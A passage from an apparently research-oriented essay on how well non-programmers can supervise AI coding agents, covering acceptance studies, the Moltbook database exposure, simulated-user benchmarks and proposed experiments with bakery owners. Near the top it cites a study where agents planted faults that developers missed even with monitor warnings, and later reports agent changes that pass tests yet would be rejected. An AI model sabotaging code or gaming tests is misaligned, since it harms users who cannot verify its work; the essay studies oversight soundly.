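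The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% in the share of wrong programs that people accepted is therefore weak evidence about how misleading current agents are. But even at the lower rate, people who could read Python, and whose only job was to decide whether a program was right, accepted three in ten of the wrong ones. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), most developers missed faults that agents had planted during a five-hour task, and many accepted them even when a monitor warned them.

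### A database open to strangers

A product's users can also all miss a fault. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, and its founder announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that on 31 January 2026, the security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key to its database in the code it sends to every visitor's browser.

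Such a key can safely be public if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could read private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and the access tokens for 1.5 million agent accounts. A stranger could have used the tokens to take over any of those accounts. The researchers were also able to change a post.

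None of this affected how the site looked or worked. About 17,000 people had registered agents on it, and they could post, vote and send messages as usual. The bakery owner could have the same problem with her customers' addresses, and trying her site more often would not reveal it. The faulty backup monitors on the healthcare platform were just as hard to notice.

The repair took several rounds and was finished just under three hours after the researchers reported the problem. The first fix closed some of the tables, but the researchers found they could still change posts. After another fix, they found more exposed tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. A user who passes such a report to her agent therefore also needs someone to confirm that the repair is complete. The founder may have been better able to handle such a report than the bakery owner, since he wrote that he'd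 had a vision for the site's technical architecture.

According to Fortune (2026), Wiz researcher Nagli said the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Wiz sells security products and neither source gives a rate, so it is unclear how common the fault is or whether professional teams introduce it less often. Still, the case shows that thousands of users can miss a serious fault that is obvious to a specialist.

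Wiz proposes that coding tools switch on the database rules by default and that hosting services scan for exposed keys. Neither safeguard would depend on the user noticing anything. Before it starts, an agent could also ask the bakery owner who should be able to read her customers' addresses. She could answer easily, but she would have to trust the agent to do what she said.

### An experiment with known faults

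To find out whether any of the help works, researchers would have to test it with people who have no programming knowledge, on software whose faults the researchers already know. They could give bakery owners a finished ordering site and randomly assign each owner to check it alone or with one kind of help. Some faults should be visible on the page, such as a wrong refund. Others should appear only in an unusual case, such as when two customers pay for the last Saturday slot at the same moment. Some should never appear on the page, such as customer records that strangers can read.

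Questions that the agent asks before it starts work would need a different version of the test, because they are meant to prevent faults. The researchers could write a request that leaves out known requirements, have the agent build the site with or without asking questions first, and count how many of those requirements the site fails to meet.

The participants should not know in advance whether their site is faulty. In Joshi's study of failure reports, people knew that the agent had failed, which removed the hardest part of the bakery owner's job. Some participants should also get a sound site, because a person who rejects everything will catch every fault. A simple score would be

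discrimination = share of faulty sites rejected − share of sound sites rejected

A group that rejects 70% of the faulty sites and 60% of the sound ones scores only 0.10, because it has mostly become suspicious of sites in general. A group that rejects 50% of the faulty sites and 10% of the sound ones misses more faults but scores 0.40, because it is better at telling the two kinds apart.

The researchers should also record whether each person opened the report, recognised the fault, asked for a repair and got one that worked. If people open the reports but overlook the faults, clearer explanations could help. If they recognise the faults but approve the site anyway, the agent could hold the release until they answer a specific question about each one. If they miss the open database whatever help they get, a bakery owner's approval can't protect her customers from that fault, and someone else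 would have to check for it before the site opens.

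## Do the available tests measure supervision by non-experts?

An experiment with real bakery owners would be slow and expensive. Many automatic tests of coding agents already exist, but most can't replace the experiment because they don't involve a user. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, which SWE-bench established. The agent receives a complete written report of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and returns a single change to the code. The change counts as correct if the software tests that failed before it now pass and those that passed before still pass. The agent's score is the share of tasks it solves.

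Neither half of the supervision gap can affect such a score, because the report specifies the requirements and the tests check the result. An agent could solve every task and still build the bakery owner a site without backups, because she could not have written such a report. A longer series of requests doesn't change this if the researchers write them all in advance.

The scores can overstate even the quality of the agent's own work. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR doesn't call this a fundamental limit of the agents, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Tests without a user leave out the corrections a user might offer as well as the mistakes a user might introduce.

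### A simulated user who reveals the requirements bit by bit

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, was an early attempt to bring the user back into the tests. It gave agents ambiguous versions of software tasks and let them ask a simulated user clarifying questions. In such tests, the simulated user mostly waits for questions and can't look at what the agent has built.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, made the simulated user more active. The researchers, from the company Scale AI, took 75 demanding tasks from three existing tests and turned each into a conversation:

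1. The simulated user sends a short, vague request.
2. The agent explores the project, proposes a plan and can ask questions. The simulated user approves almost any reasonable plan.
3. The agent writes the code and saves a version for review.
4. The simulated user inspects this version with commands for searching and reading files, then asks for one correction or addition.
5. The agent revises its code. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the simulated user has passed on every requirement and is satisfied.
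6. The checks from the original test grade the final code.

| Tasks solved | All requirements at the start | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two best models solved about half of the tasks when given complete requirements but only about a quarter in conversation, where their attempts also cost two to three and a half times as much. King and Flanigan (2026), who built a similar test called Dialogue-SWEBench, also found that better coding models are not always better in dialogue.

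Most of the drop remains even when the user isn't difficult. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user that gave the requirements when asked, and Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each solved only 29.3% of the tasks. In the demanding conversations, the two models' final code addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, according to a model that compared it with a checklist. So the agents usually learned what the user wanted but failed to write code that worked.

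The researchers had GPT 5.5 label the causes of 287 failed attempts. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions about 14%. In other cases, a new request led the agent to break something that had worked. Another 12% of the labels were for failures the simulated user caused by never mentioning a requirement that the final checks covered. For example, it asked for a function that compares a web address with a list of allowed sites, but did not say that the function also had to work without a list.

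The bakery owner could run into the same forgotten requirements and broken features, but she would supervise very differently from the simulated user in Raghavendra and colleagues' test. They modelled that user on senior developers who write short messages and insist on exact details. Its instructions include the complete requirements and tell it to inspect the code before approving anything. In one session it told the agent which settings, counters and function names the code should have. The researchers call this vibe coding because the agent writes all the code, but the user reads it. The drop from 50% to 25% therefore shows how hard it is for agents to work with a busy expert, and gives no estimate of how a non-expert would do.

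### Newer models and less reliable users

Wu and colleagues report newer scores from a comparable test, in which 11 agents tried to repair faults in 72 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% of the tasks after the first message and 76.4% by the eighth. GPT-6 Astra went from 12.5% to 81.9%, the highest final score. The tasks differ from those of Raghavendra and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over 25% comes from better models.

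The simulated users are also less expert. They may describe a symptom clearly ("Exported dates are one day early") or vaguely ("The export looks off"), and they may offer a correct cause, a wrong one or none. Wu and colleagues based the frequency of each behavior on 13,530 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Users began with a clear symptom and a correct cause in only 19% of these sessions, and stayed clear and correct for five turns in fewer than 1%.

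When the researchers replaced these users with one who was always clear and correct, three of the four agents improved slightly, by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 where solving a task in fewer turns scores higher. The fourth did slightly worse. This seems encouraging for a bakery owner who describes faults vaguely and guesses their causes wrongly.

However, these simulated users are guided by hidden tests, which the bakery owner doesn't have. After each turn, the system runs the tests and uses the results to choose what the simulated user complains about next. The conversation continues until every test passes or the turns run out. A simulated user can therefore be wrong about the cause of a fault but never approves a faulty program. If the bakery owner had such tests, she would have almost no verification gap.

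*SWE-Journey* (2026) comes closest to representing the bakery owner. One of its four simulated users is a "Non-coder" who changes the request, may confidently suggest a wrong direction, and gives no technical guidance. This user also doesn't check the work independently, whereas the bakery owner would at least order a cake and cancel it. The test can therefore show whether an agent copes without supervision, but not whether a diagram or a reviewing agent would help someone supervise. The study also has only 27 non-coder instances.

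### What recorded sessions add

Recordings of real sessions show how people direct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who agreed to publish them along with their code. It was first released in April 2026 and had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects by September.

A language model sorted the users by their behaviour in each session. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and make precise corrections, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" reverse the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Users interrupted or pushed back after about half of all prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask them a question in about 3% of turns.

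The model also rated each session's success from 0 to 100. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But the collection leaves out sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 0.8 × 73.2 = 58.6.

A user's acceptance is also not good evidence of quality. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or the users may have checked it less closely. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but greater safety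 clearly does not explain why users kept more of the agent's code.

These recordings can't be replayed unchanged to a new agent. A developer's complaint that the old agent saved its changes too early makes no sense to an agent that waited. *SWE-Together* (2026) deals with this by letting a simulated user decide when to send the recorded corrections. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) goes further by having a model work out what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. After each turn by the new agent, the simulated user judges the work by these criteria, updates its list of open requests and writes a reply in the real user's style.

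Kim and colleagues tested their simulated users on 89 recorded sessions. A model judge rated how closely the simulated replies matched the real ones in content and style, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their simulated users scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. Simulated users of the type in *SWE-INTERACT* scored 35.0 and 31.4.

They also replayed each session with two agents, one instructed to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. With a faithful simulated user, the agent that avoids these actions should do better. It won 66.3% of the comparisons using Kim and colleagues' simulated users, but only 50.6% using the *SWE-INTERACT* type, which is no better than chance. Kim and colleagues' simulated users still asked for work the real person had never requested in 52% of the replays, and in 21% they left out a request that still applied.

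Sixteen users of coding agents then provided their own sessions and watched simulated versions of themselves work with three unnamed agents, for up to three turns each. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Fourteen of the 16 ended up ranking the agents differently than they had predicted. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

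The right choice of agent may also depend on how much the user specifies. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 tasks with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third on tasks that opened with a detailed request, and the two swapped places on tasks that opened with a brief one. Each model attempted each task only once, so the rankings could easily change if the tasks were rerun. But a test that always starts with complete requirements might lead a bakery owner who gives a brief request to choose the wrong agent.

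This method could produce a realistic simulated non-expert. The bakery owner never asked about backups, so a simulated user built from her session wouldn't either. But a site without backups would lose no points, because a model writes the list of goals from the recorded session alone, and the method assumes that the user accepted whatever she did not object to. To measure her supervision, an engineer would have to write a separate list of goals that the simulated user never sees. Researchers would also need recordings from people who can't program, since developers made the recordings in *SWE-chat*.

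### Measuring the conversation as well as the result

Wang and colleagues want researchers to score how well the user and the agent work together. They call their measures of specification and verification task alignment and verifiability. A third measure concerns what happens when the user intervenes:

steerability = average of sim(τ′, τ\*)

where τ′ is what the agent does after the intervention, τ\* is what it should have done to follow it, and sim measures their similarity.

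Steerability measures whether a user can redirect the agent, but it doesn't measure whether the change is a good one. If the bakery owner decides halfway through that customers should pay at the counter, a steerable agent would remove the payment page, keep the order form and correct the confirmation emails. An agent would also score well for obeying if she told it to skip a tedious backup step.

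Verifiability, the average agreement between the user's verdict and the correct one, needs care too. Suppose a user judges ten results, of which six are correct, and approves them all. She agrees with the truth 60% of the time yet catches no fault. A more suspicious user who rejects all four faulty results and four of the six correct ones gets the same score:

| | Approves everything | Rejects most results |
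|---|---|---|
| Correct results approved | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Faulty results rejected | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Verifiability | 60% | 60% |
| Share of faulty results rejected minus share of correct ones rejected | 0 | 0.33 |

Verifiability can also rise without any improvement in supervision. If the next model gets nine of ten results right, a user who approves everything will score 90%. Researchers should therefore separately report the faults that users caught and the correct results they approved.

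### Why an informed client is not a non-expert

Most of these tests share a basic limit with the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, because the simulated user already knows every requirement. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) even gives its simulated user the reference solution, including when that user plays someone who makes vague requests.

Telling a model to act as if it knows less doesn't work well. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, and told them the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The more capable models were generally less realistic. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than the models did.

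The same difficulty probably applies to software projects, although they are very different from a reading test. A model playing the bakery owner has learned what a backup is, and that knowledge can affect its answers even if its instructions don't mention backups. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) adds that models have difficulty reproducing people's errors in reasoning. To simulate the owner realistically, a model would have to see a green mark beside "backup" and wrongly conclude that she could recover her orders.

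Limiting the information the model can use is more promising. Balog and Bakken came closer to the real pupils' results by restricting how many statements from the text the model could keep while answering. *KnowSim* (2026) gives each simulated user an explicit list of what they know. Its novices know 10% of the material well and 10% partly, struggle with 30%, and are unaware of the other half. The bakery owner's list could mark refunds as something she knows and database rules as something she has never heard of.

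Researchers would still have to compare such a simulated user with real people. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which gives simulated users different expectations of the same software, leaves human review of its simulated users and its model judge to future work. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed measured dissatisfaction. The *SWE-INTERACT* type of simulated user instead asked for unnecessary extra work in 70% of Kim and colleagues' replays. Whether a simulated user is too easy or too hard to please seems to depend on its instructions.

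A sandwiching experiment needs to compare non-experts with experts supervising the same agent, but few studies include the experts. A run in which the agent gets complete requirements is a poor substitute, because an expert would also inspect the result and ask for corrections. In the test by Wu and colleagues, agents solved far more tasks after repeated feedback, so an unsupervised agent with perfect instructions may do much worse than one supervised by an expert.

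What a test grades also matters. Zhou and colleagues mostly scored requirements documents, but a good document doesn't guarantee a good site. *SWE-INTERACT* shows that an agent can address nearly all of the user's goals and still fail the final checks.

### A test with real non-experts

Researchers could extend the experiment that uses known faults to test specification and checking together. Shop owners who can't program would all start from the same half-built site, with the same hidden faults, and each would complete it for their own shop instead of judging a finished site.

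The researchers would need to know each shop's rules before the work starts. *FlowCheck* (2026) recorded its expectations before four apps were built with each of three coding systems, and found 23 failures by checking the results against them. Asking the owner about refunds beforehand would remind her to mention them to the agent, so the researchers could ask someone else who works in the shop. An engineer would add what every shop's site needs, such as backups that can restore an order.

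There would be three groups, all using the same agent:

- *Unaided:* owners direct the agent on their own.
- *Aided:* owners also get the help under test, such as a question tree or a reviewing agent.
- *Expert-supervised:* engineers who have studied the shops' rules direct the agent.

The study would randomly choose which owners get the help. All the owners would work until they considered their sites ready to open. Engineers who don't know which group a site came from would then grade the finished software by using it. They would cancel one of three cakes, restore an order from the backup and try to open another customer's order. These grades would be more reliable than verified successes in Anthropic's session data, because those can be based on the user's own approval.

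The result for each kind of help would be

share of the gap closed = (aided − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

where each term is a group's average grade. A value of 0 means that the help made no difference, 1 means that the owners did as well as the engineers, and a negative value means that the help did harm. The figure of 62% from the experiment by Li and colleagues uses the same calculation, but with complete requirements in place of an expert. If the engineers barely beat the unaided owners, the share means little, because a difference of one point could change it completely.

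The following numbers are invented. Two thirds of the requirements concern things an owner can see, and the rest concern hidden things such as backups and access to customer records.

| Requirements met (invented) | Unaided | Aided | Expert | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Hidden | 30% | 33% | 90% | 5% |
| All | 50% | 67% | 90% | 42.5% |

This help would have made the owners good judges of what they can see but done almost nothing to protect their customers' data. The overall figure would still make the help look quite useful, so researchers should report the two kinds of requirement separately.

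The user's time also has to be measured. Kim and colleagues multiply an agent's success by (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1), where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs nine further messages where the real session needed four, its score falls to 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but it would lower the score when an owner tests refunds carefully and reports every wrong amount. It also leaves out the time she spends reading and trying the site.

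A better test would record the owner's hours and report them beside the grade. If owners with help took seven hours and owners without it took three, the extra four hours, rather than the help, might explain the improvement. A third group could work for seven hours without help to test this.

Researchers will probably still use simulated users for most tests because they cost far less than hours of work by owners and engineers. An attempt in *SWE-INTERACT* cost about $10 to $12 with the best models. The experiment with people could show which simulated users to trust. If a kind of help closed 5% of the gap in hidden requirements for real owners but 60% for simulated ones, the simulated owners' answers would probably reflect more knowledge of backups than real owners have.
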